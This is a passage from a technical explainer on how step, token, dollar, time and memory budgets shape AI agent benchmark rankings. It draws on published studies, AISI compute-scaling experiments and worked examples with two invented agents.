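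However, Claude Opus used 82.9% of its available steps, while Doubao used 34.3% and GPT-5.4 used 32.8%. Halving the caps would therefore interrupt Claude far more often than the other two. Because this analysis uses stopped-state scoring, how much Claude's score would fall depends on how good its unfinished scenes are.

Unfinished work scores lower on other curves. *OfficeTown* (2026), which tests agents on 406 office tasks, draws its curves from recorded runs scored at five caps from 8 to 48 turns. A run that had not ended by a given cap scores zero at that cap, even if most of the work was done.

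#### Humans and agents in 2024

In an earlier and better-known case, the ranking of agents and people reversed. *RE-Bench* (2024), from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared the two on seven machine-learning research tasks. With a total of two hours per task, the best agents scored four times as high as the human experts. With eight hours the experts were narrowly ahead, and with 32 hours they scored twice as high as the best agent.

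The agents' totals and the experts' 32 hours were both made up of several shorter attempts, with the best one counting, so the result doesn't describe one agent working for 32 hours without a break. The models date from 2024, and agents have improved so much since then that a crossing point near eight hours is now only of historical interest. The newer studies discussed here compare agents with one another rather than with experts.

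### Unequal gains without a swap

In the tests by Ye and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro gained far more from extra reasoning than GPT-5.4, but never overtook it. The table shows the share of 161 workflow tasks that each model passed on all three attempts, and its average number of tool calls. Unlike a step budget, the reasoning effort setting does not end the run at a fixed limit.

| Reasoning effort | GPT-5.4 | Tool calls | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Tool calls |
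|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 57.8% | 12.5 | 32.3% | 5.9 |
| Medium | 61.5% | 15.1 | 34.2% | 6.2 |
| High | 60.2% | 18.1 | 55.9% | 11.6 |

GPT-5.4 led at every effort level, but its lead shrank from 25.5 points to 4.3. Nearly all of Gemini's improvement came between medium and high effort, where it also almost doubled its tool calls. GPT-5.4 already made more calls at low effort than Gemini did at high effort, which may be why it had less to gain.

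Testing only low and medium effort would have given a misleading picture here. Gemini gained 1.9 points between the two levels and GPT-5.4 gained 3.7, so a reader might have expected the gap to widen.

Gemini's rank among the other models is less stable. At high effort, it placed seventh of 14 on these tasks. With its low-effort score, it would place thirteenth if every other model stayed at its highest setting. That comparison would be unfair, but it happens when a leaderboard mixes entries with different settings.

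### Agents whose order held

The clearest case of a ranking that did not change with the budget comes from WebShop, a simulated online store where an agent must find and buy a product that matches a description. The agent earns a reward between 0 and 1 for how well its purchase fits, and 0 if it never buys. In *Represented but Not Used*, Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026) ran three models on the same 1,502 tasks, first with WebShop's usual cap of 15 steps and then with a cap of 30.

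| Model | Cap (steps) | Average reward | Runs with a purchase | Average steps | Runs with a loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15 | 0.509 | 76.0% | 6.6 | 8.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 30 | 0.517 | 78.0% | 9.8 | 9.5% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 15 | 0.293 | 51.5% | 7.0 | 29.4% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 30 | 0.297 | 52.8% | 11.3 | 30.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 15 | 0.250 | 41.0% | 10.9 | 36.3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 30 | 0.284 | 46.9% | 19.4 | 53.3% |

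The order stayed the same, with the smallest model far ahead, even though not all runs had finished by step 15. Raising the cap from 15 to 30 can add at most 15 steps to a run, and GPT-OSS's average run grew by 8.5 steps. If its runs were otherwise the same, the lower cap must have cut off at least 57% of them. By the same calculation, it cut off at least 28% of the larger Qwen model's runs and at least 21% of the smaller one's.

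Most of these runs were making no progress. Doubling the cap raised GPT-OSS's purchase rate by only six points, while the share of its runs containing a loop (two actions alternating at least twice) rose by 17 points. Luo and colleagues found that the larger Qwen model often browsed for a long time without buying anything, so extra steps gave it more time to browse.

The order was stable only across the two caps tested. GPT-OSS cut its gap to the larger Qwen model from 0.043 to 0.013. If each model kept gaining at its own rate per doubling of the cap, their scores would be equal at about 40 steps. But over half of GPT-OSS's runs contained loops, so there is no good reason to assume its gains would continue.

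#### Research agents

The flat stretch between 10 and 15 tool calls in *EpiBench* comes partly from the test's design. The agent answers a series of linked questions about scientific papers. It must answer the last one from memory, with its tools switched off, so a higher cap can't directly help it there. When the researchers allowed tools on that question, success rose substantially. An agent that reaches the cap on an earlier question also gets one more chance to answer, which reduces the effect of a low cap.

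The paper does not discuss whether the order of the models changed with the cap, but the flat curves make a change unlikely. With the default cap of 10, GPT-5.2 completed 39.6% of the 102 question chains, Kimi K2.5 35.4% and GPT-5 Mini 24.5%. Lower in the ranking, Gemini 2.5 Pro and two versions of Qwen3-VL were each one chain apart. Those three could easily change places in a rerun with the same cap.

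In *AGENTIDEABENCH*, Mo, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had agents search the scientific literature and propose a research idea, which other models scored from 1 to 10. To choose the benchmark's cap on calls, they tested five models with six caps between 1 and 20. No model gained significantly between 5 and 10 calls. Four also showed no gain between 10 and 20, but Qwen3.5-9B improved by 0.45 points.

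The agents used only 21% to 38% of a 20-call budget, or about four to eight calls, so a cap of 10 would rarely have stopped a typical run. That makes Qwen's late gain a little surprising, though Mo and colleagues found that how much of the budget a model used did not predict whether it benefited. The test used a single batch of runs, but if the gain is real, it could affect the ranking, because the eight best models in the main benchmark scored within 1.39 points of each other.

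*Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols* reports a similar limit for search agents trained with four methods. No method gained more than 0.3 points when the agent had a larger search budget in testing than in training. Raising the cap above the trained level is therefore unlikely to change the methods' order unless their scores are almost tied.

### What decides whether the order changes

A trailing agent overtakes the leader only if its gain from the larger budget exceeds the leader's gain by more than the initial gap between them. The table applies this test to four pairs of agents, with WebShop rewards multiplied by 100.

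| Trailing agent or model, and rival | Budget change | Starting gap | Extra gain over rival | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough, behind Quick | 20 to 40 steps | 17 | 19 | Changes |
| GPT-OSS, behind Llama 70B (GSM8K) | 256 to 512 tokens | 13.8 | 16.4 | Changes |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, behind GPT-5.4 | Low to high effort | 25.5 | 21.2 | Holds |
| GPT-OSS, behind Qwen2.5-32B (WebShop) | 15 to 30 steps | 4.3 | 3.0 | Holds |

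Gemini gained more on its rival than either of the two models that overtook theirs did, but it started too far behind to overtake. A small gap doesn't guarantee a change in ranking either. The WebShop models were close, but their order stayed the same.

The share of runs that the cap cuts off limits how much an agent can gain from a higher cap, as in the *Odysseys* example. Under completion-only scoring, if the agent doesn't know the cap and only 5% of its runs were cut off, raising the cap can add at most five points, which is too little to make up a ten-point deficit.

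The same step limit can affect agents very differently on the same tasks. *CLASHarness* (2026), a benchmark of computer tasks in which several agents can get in each other's way, tested caps of 20, 30 and 40 steps. The 20-step cap ended 0.5% of Claude Opus 5's rounds, 3.3% of Claude Sonnet 5's and 89.2% of Gemini 3.5 Flash's. Doubling the cap to 40 raised the pass rates of the two Claude models by 1.8 and 0.5 points, and Gemini's from 3.0% to 13.0%.

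Opus gained more than the share of its rounds that the cap had ended, so some of the gain probably comes from variation between runs. Gemini gained far less than its share of capped rounds would allow. It used many of its extra steps to reread files and repeat commands, and 44.1% of its rounds still hit the 40-step cap. Whether an agent gains from a larger budget therefore depends on what it was doing when the cap stopped it.

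Whether agents could still make progress with more steps helps to explain the mixed results. In *DeepStress*, some agents were still finding correct answers when a low cap stopped them, and the ranking changed with a higher cap. A higher cap helped little in WebShop, where agents were often repeating the same actions, or in AgentIdeaBench, where most agents had already finished.

The cut-off rate also depends on which resource the cap limits. *AgentHop* (2026), which tests 19 models on questions about linked scientific papers, limits turns, tokens, and a pool of 30 points that tool calls use up. Models that make several tool calls per turn, such as GPT-5.4 and GLM-5.1, tend to empty the pool before reaching the other two caps. A smaller pool would hurt these models most, even if a lower turn limit would hardly affect them.

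## Choosing the unit of the budget

The unit on the horizontal axis of a budget curve can determine which agent leads. Five units are common.

| Unit | What it measures | Who should use it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps | Rounds of model call and action | Researchers comparing models in one harness | One step may hold one action or many |
| Tool calls | Use of search engines, databases and other tools | Teams whose tools are expensive or rate-limited | One call may list a folder or run an hour of tests |
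| Tokens | Text the model reads and writes | Teams running their own models, researchers comparing harnesses | A total mixes tokens with very different prices |
| Dollars | What the buyer pays | Anyone who pays a provider by the token | Prices change |
| Time | How long the user waits | Anyone with a deadline | Servers and hardware affect it |

### Steps and tool calls

Steps are easy to count and don't depend on prices or hardware, so another lab can apply the same cap a year later. They work best when every agent runs in the same harness, but even then the amount of work in a step varies.

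*OpenComputer* (Wei, Ma et al., 2026) tested eight models on 1,000 desktop tasks. GPT-5.4 averaged 19.0 steps per task and Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 31.5, partly because GPT-5.4 often packed several low-level operations into one step. An agent that clicks on a spreadsheet cell, types a number and presses Enter in one step uses a third as many steps as an agent that does these one at a time. A step cap therefore allows GPT-5.4 more actions than the other models.

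Steps also differ in how long they take. EvoCUA-8B, a small open model, averaged 67.0 steps per run and Kimi-K2.6 averaged 35.7. But EvoCUA took 9.7 seconds per step and Kimi took 33.0, so an average EvoCUA run lasted about 11 minutes and an average Kimi run about 20.

Step counts are harder to compare across harnesses because each harness defines a turn differently. In *GameLogicBench* (2026), which tests coding agents on video-game logic, every model solved the most tasks in the Claude Code harness but used the fewest turns in Codex. A tight cap on turns could put Codex ahead of Claude Code.

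A budget of tool calls makes sense when a tool is scarce, such as a search engine that charges per query. The count depends on how the harness divides up its tools. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) compared three harnesses on a repaired version of SWE-Bench Pro. One, mini-SWE-agent, gives the model only a shell tool, while the other two, Pi and OpenCode, add separate tools for reading, searching and editing. A model can read five files with one shell command or with five calls to a reading tool, so it is usually better to cap calls to the scarce tool than to cap all calls.

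### Tokens

For a team that runs its own model, tokens are a rough measure of computing work, but the harness greatly affects how many tokens an agent uses.

In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) ran two models in three harnesses on 50 command-line tasks. These are the results for Qwen 3.6 Plus. Tokens per solved task include tokens spent on failed tasks.

| Harness | Tasks solved | Tokens per solved task | Average turns |
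|---|---|---|---|
| Goose | 48% | 28,142 | 18.0 |
| OpenHands-SDK | 50% | 841,201 | 26.0 |
| OpenCode | 50% | 1,147,740 | 21.7 |

OpenCode used about 41 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose, although their pass rates were two points apart. With the second model, MiniMax M2.5, the token gap was similar and the pass rates were eight points apart.

Some of this gap probably comes from differences in how the harnesses count tokens. Goose's figure comes to only about 750 tokens per turn, which is very little for a harness that has to resend its instructions and the conversation with every call. Goose reports only a single total, which may leave out much of the resent text. Vats and Golev acknowledge that the harnesses count tokens differently, though they consider the 40-fold ratio robust. The comparison between OpenHands-SDK and OpenCode is more reliable because both report tokens in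 the same format. OpenCode used 1.4 times as many tokens as OpenHands-SDK with Qwen and 1.8 times as many with MiniMax, for the same pass rates.

Dan and colleagues found a difference of similar size. Kimi K3 used 2.6 million tokens per solved task in mini-SWE-agent, where it scored 97.5%, and 1.3 million in Pi, where it scored 96.0%. GLM-5.3 used between 3.5 and 3.7 million in all three harnesses, so the effect of a harness on token use also depends on the model.

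The harness also affects time and cost. In *LoLBench* (2026), which tests coding agents on large software systems, Claude Opus 5 solved 14 tasks in both Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent. With mini-SWE-agent it took 3.2 times as long, wrote 5.0 times as many tokens and cost 2.8 times as much.

### Dollars, and the price of cached text

A token total is a poor guide to cost because providers charge different prices for different tokens. When a harness resends a conversation, the provider has already processed most of it and can reuse the stored result. It charges much less for these cached tokens than for new input tokens, and it charges the most for tokens the model writes.

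Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Context Has a Price*, calculate the cost of a run as

cost = U + c × C + p × O

U, C and O are the numbers of uncached input, cached input and output tokens, each totalled over the whole run. c is the price of a cached input token and p the price of an output token, both relative to the price of an uncached input token. In price lists from October 2026, c is between 0.025 and 0.1, and p is 5 or 6.

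For example, Quick read 70,000 tokens and wrote 2,100 in its seven-step bug fix. Its first call contained 4,000 new tokens and each of the other six added 2,000, so 16,000 of the tokens Quick read were uncached and 54,000 were cached. The table shows the run's price with p = 5, first with a 90% discount on cached tokens and then with no discount.

| | c = 0.1 | c = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Uncached input | 16,000 | 16,000 |
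| Cached input | 5,400 | 54,000 |
| Output | 10,500 | 10,500 |
| Total | 31,900 | 80,500 |
| Cost at $2 per million | 6.4 cents | 16.1 cents |

The same run costs 2.5 times as much without the discount. The ratio is larger for long runs, because more of what the model reads is text it has already read. In tests by Yang and colleagues with p = 4, the average run of Qwen3.6-27B cost 149,000 units at c = 0.1 and 901,000 at c = 1.

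A change in the cache price can also change which agent is cheaper. Yang and colleagues tested a common way of shortening prompts, in which the harness hides all but the last ten tool results. Hiding a result changes an earlier part of the conversation, so the provider can't reuse its stored work beyond that point and charges full price for the rest. For Qwen3.6-27B, hiding old results cut the cost by 19% at c = 1 but raised it by 116% at c = 0.1, while the share of tasks solved hardly changed.

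Weinberger and Hozez (2026), in *Token Reduction Is Not Cost Reduction*, found something similar in real Claude Code bills. Their most aggressive compression method removed 38.4% of the tokens in tool results, yet the bill rose 6.8%. Tool results had accounted for only about 3% of the cost, and compression sometimes made the agent take extra turns.

Their version of the formula also includes a charge for storing text in the cache, at 1.25 times the normal input price. If the provider stored all of Quick's new input, the run would cost 7.2 cents instead of 6.4. Even this fuller formula left 8.7% of the billed dollars unexplained, so the provider's bill is worth keeping along with the token counts.

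Dollar figures go out of date whenever a provider changes its prices. Anyone who has separate counts for each type of token can reprice an old run, but a single total isn't enough. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a cost of $397 per task for GPT-6 Astra, with no discount for cached tokens. The real bill would probably be much lower, but the paper's cost table gives input and output tokens as one sum, so a reader can't work out how much lower.

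Another approach is to cap a weighted token count. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026) limits each run to 10 hours and 5 million tokens, counting output tokens double and cached tokens at one tenth. Fixed weights keep the cap the same when prices change. But providers charge five or six times as much for output as for new input, so this cap is more lenient than a dollar cap for agents that write a lot.

### Time

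Time is the natural unit when somebody is waiting for the result. *Timely Machine* (2026) describes an agent's total time as the time the model spends generating text plus the time its tools take to run, summed over all steps. A time limit restricts both, but in proportions that vary. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026), tools took 54% to 73% of the time, so the limit mostly restricted how much code the agents could run. In the tests by Li and colleagues, agents spent 48% to 76% of each run waiting for the model.

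Li and colleagues gave 15 models up to three hours for each of 77 command-line tasks. Two of those models look very different depending on the unit:

| | Hunyuan hy4 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 15 | 32 |
| Steps to solve a task (median) | 58 | 68 |
| Model calls per task | 79 | 175 |
| Tokens per task | 4.4 million | 33.5 million |
| Cost per task, without cache discount | $3.71 | $67.60 |
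| Time waiting for the model, per task | 103 minutes | 80 minutes |

Hy4 needed fewer steps than GPT-5.6 Sol for the tasks it solved, but each step took 141 seconds. With a limit of one hour instead of three, it would have ranked ninth instead of fourth. A step cap would have hidden this weakness. On the other hand, hy4's low token use and cost are partly a result of its slowness, since it completed fewer than 80 steps before the three hours ran out. (Tencent makes hy4, and its researchers also led the work on the benchmark.)

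The way an agent controls software also affects how long it takes. On 343 of the desktop tasks in *OpenComputer*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 622 seconds per task using the screen and 141 using the command line. It solved 73.0% of the tasks using the screen and 67.2% using the command line. With a five-minute limit, it would probably solve more using the command line.

The main drawback of measuring the budget in time is that time partly measures the speed of the servers. *Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark* (2025) advises comparing times only between models run on the same hardware and configuration. According to Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, pass rates seemed to vary with the time of day, probably because the model responded more slowly when traffic was heavy. Anthropic has not measured this effect formally.

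### Quick and Thorough in dollars and minutes

On the second set of 100 invented tasks, Quick led at budgets below about 37 steps and Thorough led at larger ones. Suppose that a step costs $0.02 for Quick and $0.05 for Thorough, which sends longer prompts. Suppose also that a step takes 30 seconds for Quick, whose model runs on slow servers, and 10 seconds for Thorough. The numbers of solved tasks in the table come from converting each budget into steps and reading the step curves, with interpolation on a logarithmic scale where necessary.

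| Budget per task | Quick's steps | Quick solves | Thorough's steps | Thorough solves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.50 | 25 | 44 | 10 | 5 |
| $1.00 | 50 | 49 | 20 | 25 |
| $2.00 | 100 | 50 | 40 | 50 |
| $4.00 | 200 | 50 | 80 | 65 |
| 5 minutes | 10 | 30 | 30 | 40 |
| 10 minutes | 20 | 42 | 60 | 59 |
| 20 minutes | 40 | 48 | 120 | 68 |

When the budget is measured in dollars, the curves meet at $2.00, which buys 100 steps of Quick but only 40 of Thorough. Quick stays ahead well beyond 37 steps, where the curves cross when the budget is measured in steps, because each step of Thorough costs more.

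When the budget is measured in minutes, Thorough is ahead at all three limits, by about 59 tasks to 42 at ten minutes. If the curves cross, they cross below five minutes, where Quick has taken fewer than 10 steps and there is no data. The better agent at a small budget therefore depends on the unit. Quick is better on a budget of 50 cents per task, but Thorough is better on a budget of five minutes per task.

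A fixed price per step is a simplification, since later steps usually cost more. In tests by Li and colleagues, the first hour accounted for 18% of the total cost and the third for 51%, although a cache discount would narrow that difference. A real conversion should therefore price each step separately. Yang and colleagues do this in *Done, But Still Working* by applying the pricing formula to every point in a recorded run.

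### Memory and processor limits

Coding agents usually work inside a container, an isolated environment with a set amount of memory and processor capacity. If the agent's programs need more memory than this, the system may shut the container down. These limits act as a hidden budget because they can end a run but rarely appear beside the score.

Anthropic measured how memory and processor limits affect scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks that recommends an amount of each resource for every task. It ran the same Claude model in the same harness under six settings, from strict enforcement of the recommended amounts to no limit. The score was 6 points higher with no limit than with strict enforcement.

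The first increases in resources mainly prevented crashes. Infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% under strict enforcement to 2.1% when the container could use three times the recommended amounts. The score did not change significantly over that range, because most of the runs that had crashed would have failed anyway. Between three times the recommended amounts and no limit, errors fell by only another 1.6 points, but the score rose by almost 4 points. In that range, the extra resources were helping the agent solve tasks it could not solve before.

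A task that involves fitting a statistical model shows how a memory limit could change a ranking. Some models begin by installing a large set of data-science packages. Under a tight limit, the container runs out of memory during the installation, before the agent has written any of its solution. Other models write the mathematics themselves with Python's standard library, which needs much less memory. A tight limit favors the second approach, much as a tight step cap favors Quick. Anthropic did not report how rival agents ranked under each setting, so memory limits are a plausible but unobserved cause of rank inversions.

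The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where five times the memory raised the score by 1.54 points. Anthropic recommends treating leads of less than 3 points with suspicion unless the resource settings are known to match. It also advises benchmark maintainers to publish, for each task, both the resources a container is guaranteed and the higher level at which the system shuts it down. A large enough gap between the two prevents a brief spike in memory use from ending a run.

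Limits on individual commands are also easy to miss. In the tests by Dan and colleagues, mini-SWE-agent stopped any command after 30 seconds, while Pi and OpenCode had no such limit. An agent whose tests take a minute would have to run them in the background in mini-SWE-agent but not in the other two.

### Which unit to use

The best unit measures whichever resource runs out first in deployment. For a company that pays for a thousand bug fixes a night, that unit is probably dollars, while for an engineer waiting for a fix during an outage, it is minutes. Researchers who only want to compare models in a single harness can use steps if they define what counts as a step.

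Whichever unit they choose, evaluators should log all the others at every step. They should record uncached, cached and output tokens separately, along with any charge for storing text in the cache. They should also separate model time from tool time, since a faster server shortens only model time. The log should include the number of calls to each tool, the date of the price list, and the memory and processor limits.

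Caching can distort cost comparisons when several versions of an agent run on the same server at once, because one version can reuse text cached for another. In *Context Has a Price*, giving the agent retrieved code appeared to raise costs by 8%, but the increase was 36% after Yang and colleagues removed the cache hits that came from other runs.

With these records, one set of runs can produce a curve in every unit, as long as the agent would have acted the same way under each kind of cap. The curves can't extend past the point where the original cap stopped the runs. For example, Quick's result at $4.00 requires data up to 200 steps, but the step data end at 160. The table's figure of 50 tasks therefore depends on the assumption that Quick's plateau continues.

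## Choosing the range of budgets

After choosing a unit, an evaluator has to decide where the curve starts and stops. A curve that stops too early can miss the crossing point. On the second set of invented tasks, an evaluator who stopped at 20 steps could truthfully report that Quick led at every budget tested, and a reader with a budget of 40 steps would pick the wrong agent.

### Scores taken while the curve is rising

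If the curve is still rising at the cap, the score is a lower bound on what the agent can do. Thorough's result at 20 steps shows that it can solve at least 25 of the 100 tasks, allowing for some luck in the runs. The evaluator can also say that Quick leads at 20 steps, but can't conclude that, with more steps, Thorough would still fail the other 75 tasks or Quick would keep its lead.

A curve that has levelled off suggests that a larger budget would add little, but only under the same harness and rules. A limit on the length of single commands, or a harness that loses the record of earlier work, can flatten the curve for a model that would otherwise keep improving.

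The choice of range matters most when someone uses a low score to argue that a model is safe. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government body that tests advanced models, gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens but might succeed 30% of the time with 50 million. That difference could put the model on the other side of a safety threshold.

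### An experiment with budgets of up to 100 million tokens

The broadest measurement of how far curves keep rising also comes from AISI. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) covers 12 models and seven benchmarks, with caps of 5 to 100 million tokens per run. Six OpenAI and Anthropic models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, attempted the five main benchmarks. The other two benchmarks are cybersecurity tests, and their results come from earlier AISI runs of ten models on one and five on the other.

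All the main runs used one simple harness with three features that let an agent spend a large budget:

- The token caps were far above the usual ones on most of the benchmarks.
- When the conversation passed 130,000 tokens, the harness replaced the earlier turns with a summary written by the model. This is called context compaction, and it lets a run continue past the limit of the model's context window.
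- The agent could submit up to 999 answers in one run. The harness ended the run if three or more submissions in a row were equivalent.

Each model attempted each task ten times. In five of the runs, the agent learned after each submission whether it was correct, and the run ended at the first correct one. In the other five, it learned only that the harness had saved its answer. A run counted as solved if any of its answers was correct, so the curves could not fall as the step budget increased.

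To see what the larger budgets added, the researchers needed to know what budgets other evaluators use, but of the 61 published sources they checked, 42 gave no token limit and 57 gave no cap on turns. For the two software benchmarks, they counted the tokens each agent had used in their own runs by the point where the published time or turn limit would have stopped it.

The table shows the average gain between the typical budget and the study's cap. Where typical budgets vary, it uses the highest. The last column divides the gain by the base-10 logarithm of the ratio between the two budgets. This gives the gain per tenfold increase in budget, which can be compared across all five benchmarks.

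| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | Cap (tokens) | Gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced math) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

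The gains on Terminal-Bench and SWE-Bench Pro both look small, but for different reasons. The Terminal-Bench cap was only 1.4 times the highest typical budget, which left little room for a gain. Its curve was rising faster than the one for Humanity's Last Exam. On SWE-Bench Pro, almost doubling the budget barely improved performance.

The two large gains need careful interpretation. The FrontierMath set has only 12 tasks, so a gain of 11.7 points means an average of 1.4 more tasks solved, and the gain varied widely between models. On Humanity's Last Exam, the models had no tools and could use at most 16,000 reasoning tokens per call, so a larger budget mostly let them produce more answers. The gain was 15.5 points when the agent was told whether each answer was right and 8.3 points when it wasn't. Even 8.3 points is a generous estimate, since an agent without feedback wouldn't know which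 of its answers to submit.

### A test for the plateau

Whether a curve looks flat depends partly on how someone has drawn the chart. McFadyen and colleagues therefore use a number, the rate of improvement at the cap:

g = (y(cap) − y(cap/2)) / log10(2)

Here y(cap) is the score at the cap and y(cap/2) is the score at half the cap. Dividing by log10(2), which is about 0.301, converts the gain from one doubling into a gain per tenfold increase. The researchers count the remaining growth as weak if g is below 1 point, which means the last doubling added less than about 0.3 points.

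On the second set of invented tasks, with a cap of 160 steps, Quick solves 50 tasks at both 80 and 160 steps, so its g is 0. Thorough goes from 65 to 70, which gives

g = (70 − 65) / 0.301 = 16.6 points per tenfold increase

Quick has reached a plateau. Thorough has not, so its score of 70 is a lower bound.

The threshold is strict for a small benchmark. With 100 tasks and one run of each, a single success in the last doubling gives a g of 3.3, so the curve meets the threshold only if the agent solves nothing new. On FrontierMath, each model had 60 runs per feedback condition (12 tasks, five runs each), and one such success would give a g of 5.5. The number of successes in the last doubling is therefore worth reporting alongside g.

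A flat stretch can also come before a rise. In the *Gym-Anything* tests, Gemini 3 Flash had a g of 1.7 at 100 steps, yet its score more than doubled when the cap rose to 200. A plateau near zero may just mean the budget is still too small for any of the work.

By this test, the benchmarks in the AISI study differed a great deal:

- On Terminal-Bench, all six models were still improving at 10 million tokens.
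- On AISI's 71 short hacking challenges, all ten models were still improving at 50 million.
- On The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network, three of five models were still improving at 100 million. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had levelled off at a low score and Claude Mythos Preview at a high one.
- On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early and the later ones mostly kept improving.
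- On Humanity's Last Exam and SWE-Bench Pro, the result depended on the model and on whether it received feedback.
- On HealthBench, every model levelled off within the typical budget.

It also helps to check what share of runs the cap cuts off. On SWE-Bench Pro with feedback, agents solved the task in 68.7% of runs and repeated the same answer until the harness stopped them in 31.0%. Only 0.3% of runs reached the token cap, so raising it could add at most 0.3 points to the solve rate. On Terminal-Bench with feedback, 13.2% of runs reached the cap, so raising it there could add up to 13.2 points.

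### Why newer models need a wider range

McFadyen and colleagues also examined what had improved from one generation of models to the next, separating reach, efficiency and reliability. Reach is the share of tasks that a model solves in at least two runs. For those tasks, efficiency is the number of output tokens the model needs, and reliability is the share of runs in which it solves them.

The table shows the estimated change from the oldest model to the newest, for a task of average difficulty. A dash means the change was not statistically significant.

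| Benchmark | Reach (points) | Output tokens per solution | Reliability (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | +63 | – | +61 |
| Hacking challenges | +49 | −75% | +22 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | +25 | −33% | +15 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | +19 | – | +22 |
| HealthBench | +10 | −49% | – |
| SWE-Bench Pro | +4 | −19% | +10 |

In the formula S(b) = R × F(b), reach and reliability raise R, the height of the plateau, while efficiency raises F at small budgets. Reach improved on all six benchmarks, reliability on five, and efficiency on four. McFadyen and colleagues consider efficiency the least consistent of the three. A newer model's lead therefore tends to grow with the budget, so a low cap understates it.

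Newer models also tended to start solving tasks with fewer tokens, although that pattern is weak. Older models therefore don't necessarily do better at small budgets.

Newer models generally do better than their predecessors, but they do worse on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the benchmark, according to AISI's *More compute, more capability* (July 2026). Some of these reversals could be due to chance, since the model may have attempted each task only a few times. A team that replaces an old model should still rerun its own tasks, because the average curve can rise while results on a particular kind of work get worse.

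In *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, Tillman (2026) suggests why the curves of newer models extend further. Early reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 probably improved with more reasoning only up to the largest amount used in training. Some recent models keep improving well beyond that point, which Tillman calls "compute extrapolation".

He uses two numbers to describe how a model improves past the budget it used in training. The ceiling is the multiple of the training budget at which improvement stops. For example, a model that used up to 100,000 tokens per task in training and kept improving up to 2 million would have a ceiling of 20. The slope compares the improvement past the training budget with what the earlier part of the curve would predict. A slope of 1 means the model improves as fast as before, and a slope of 0 means it has stopped improving.

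Outsiders can't calculate either number because they don't know how much computation a developer used per task in training. Evaluators therefore can't look up where a new model's curve should level off, and a cap that was high enough for earlier models may be too low for it.

### One long run or several short ones

An evaluator can use a large budget for one long run or several shorter ones. AISI compared the two by dividing the same total number of tokens among up to ten independent runs. A task counted as solved if any run solved it.

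Whether splitting the budget helps depends on why the agent fails. Suppose Thorough has 160 steps per task. It solves 70 of 100 tasks in a single run, and 50 in each of four 40-step runs. If it solves the same 50 tasks every time, splitting the budget loses 20 tasks. If every task has an independent 50% chance of being solved in each run, at least one of the four runs succeeds on about 94 tasks. Real agents fall between these two cases.

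These are the averages across six models at each benchmark's full cap. For HealthBench, which gives partial credit, a task counts as solved if the answer scores above the median.

| Benchmark | One run | Ten shorter runs | Total budget at which ten runs pull ahead (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 50.1% | 78.4% | 23,000 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 41.7% | 60.6% | 219,000 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 65.7% | 72.0% | 5–10 million |
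| FrontierMath | 62.5% | 65.3% | 9–10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67.3% | 70.1% | 23–30 million |

Splitting the budget into ten short runs starts to help at small budgets on the two question-and-answer benchmarks, where starting over loses little progress. On the other three, the agent has to build up work in its environment, and the short runs match one long run only near the budget cap. The newest models generally gained less from splitting. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 all did worse with ten short runs than with one long one.

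Retries help only if someone can recognize the correct result, and a doctor reading ten different pieces of medical advice may not be able to tell which one is correct.

The gain from letting an agent resubmit within one run similarly depends on whether its answers are checked. On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmission added 25.2 points when the agent learned whether it was right and 9.3 when it did not. The difference was smaller on SWE-Bench Pro, where resubmission added 16.0 points with feedback and 12.7 without. On the other three benchmarks, feedback had no statistically significant effect on whether the agent eventually succeeded.

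The number of submissions needed to get 90% of the gain also varied. It was three or four on FrontierMath, HealthBench and SWE-Bench Pro, and 12 or 13 on Humanity's Last Exam. On Terminal-Bench, it was five with feedback and 14 without it.

These results give one practical reason to stop extending a curve. If a reliable check exists and several short runs beat one long run, few users would spend a larger budget on a single run. An evaluator can then measure the multi-run curve instead.

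### Longer tasks need larger budgets

Task length gives a first idea of how high the cap should be. AISI's July article covers 78 hacking challenges and 211 software tasks from METR, and compares the time a skilled person would need for each task with the fewest tokens any tested agent used to solve it. The number of tokens needed grows roughly as human time to the power of 0.7 to 1.0, so a task that takes a person ten times as long needs about five to ten times as many tokens.

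As a rule of thumb, AISI also suggests thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour and billions for a week. These numbers rise faster than the fitted relationship, under which an hour-long task should need at most about 60 times as many tokens as a one-minute task, not a thousand times. The fitted exponent is the safer guide for scaling up from tasks an evaluator has already measured.

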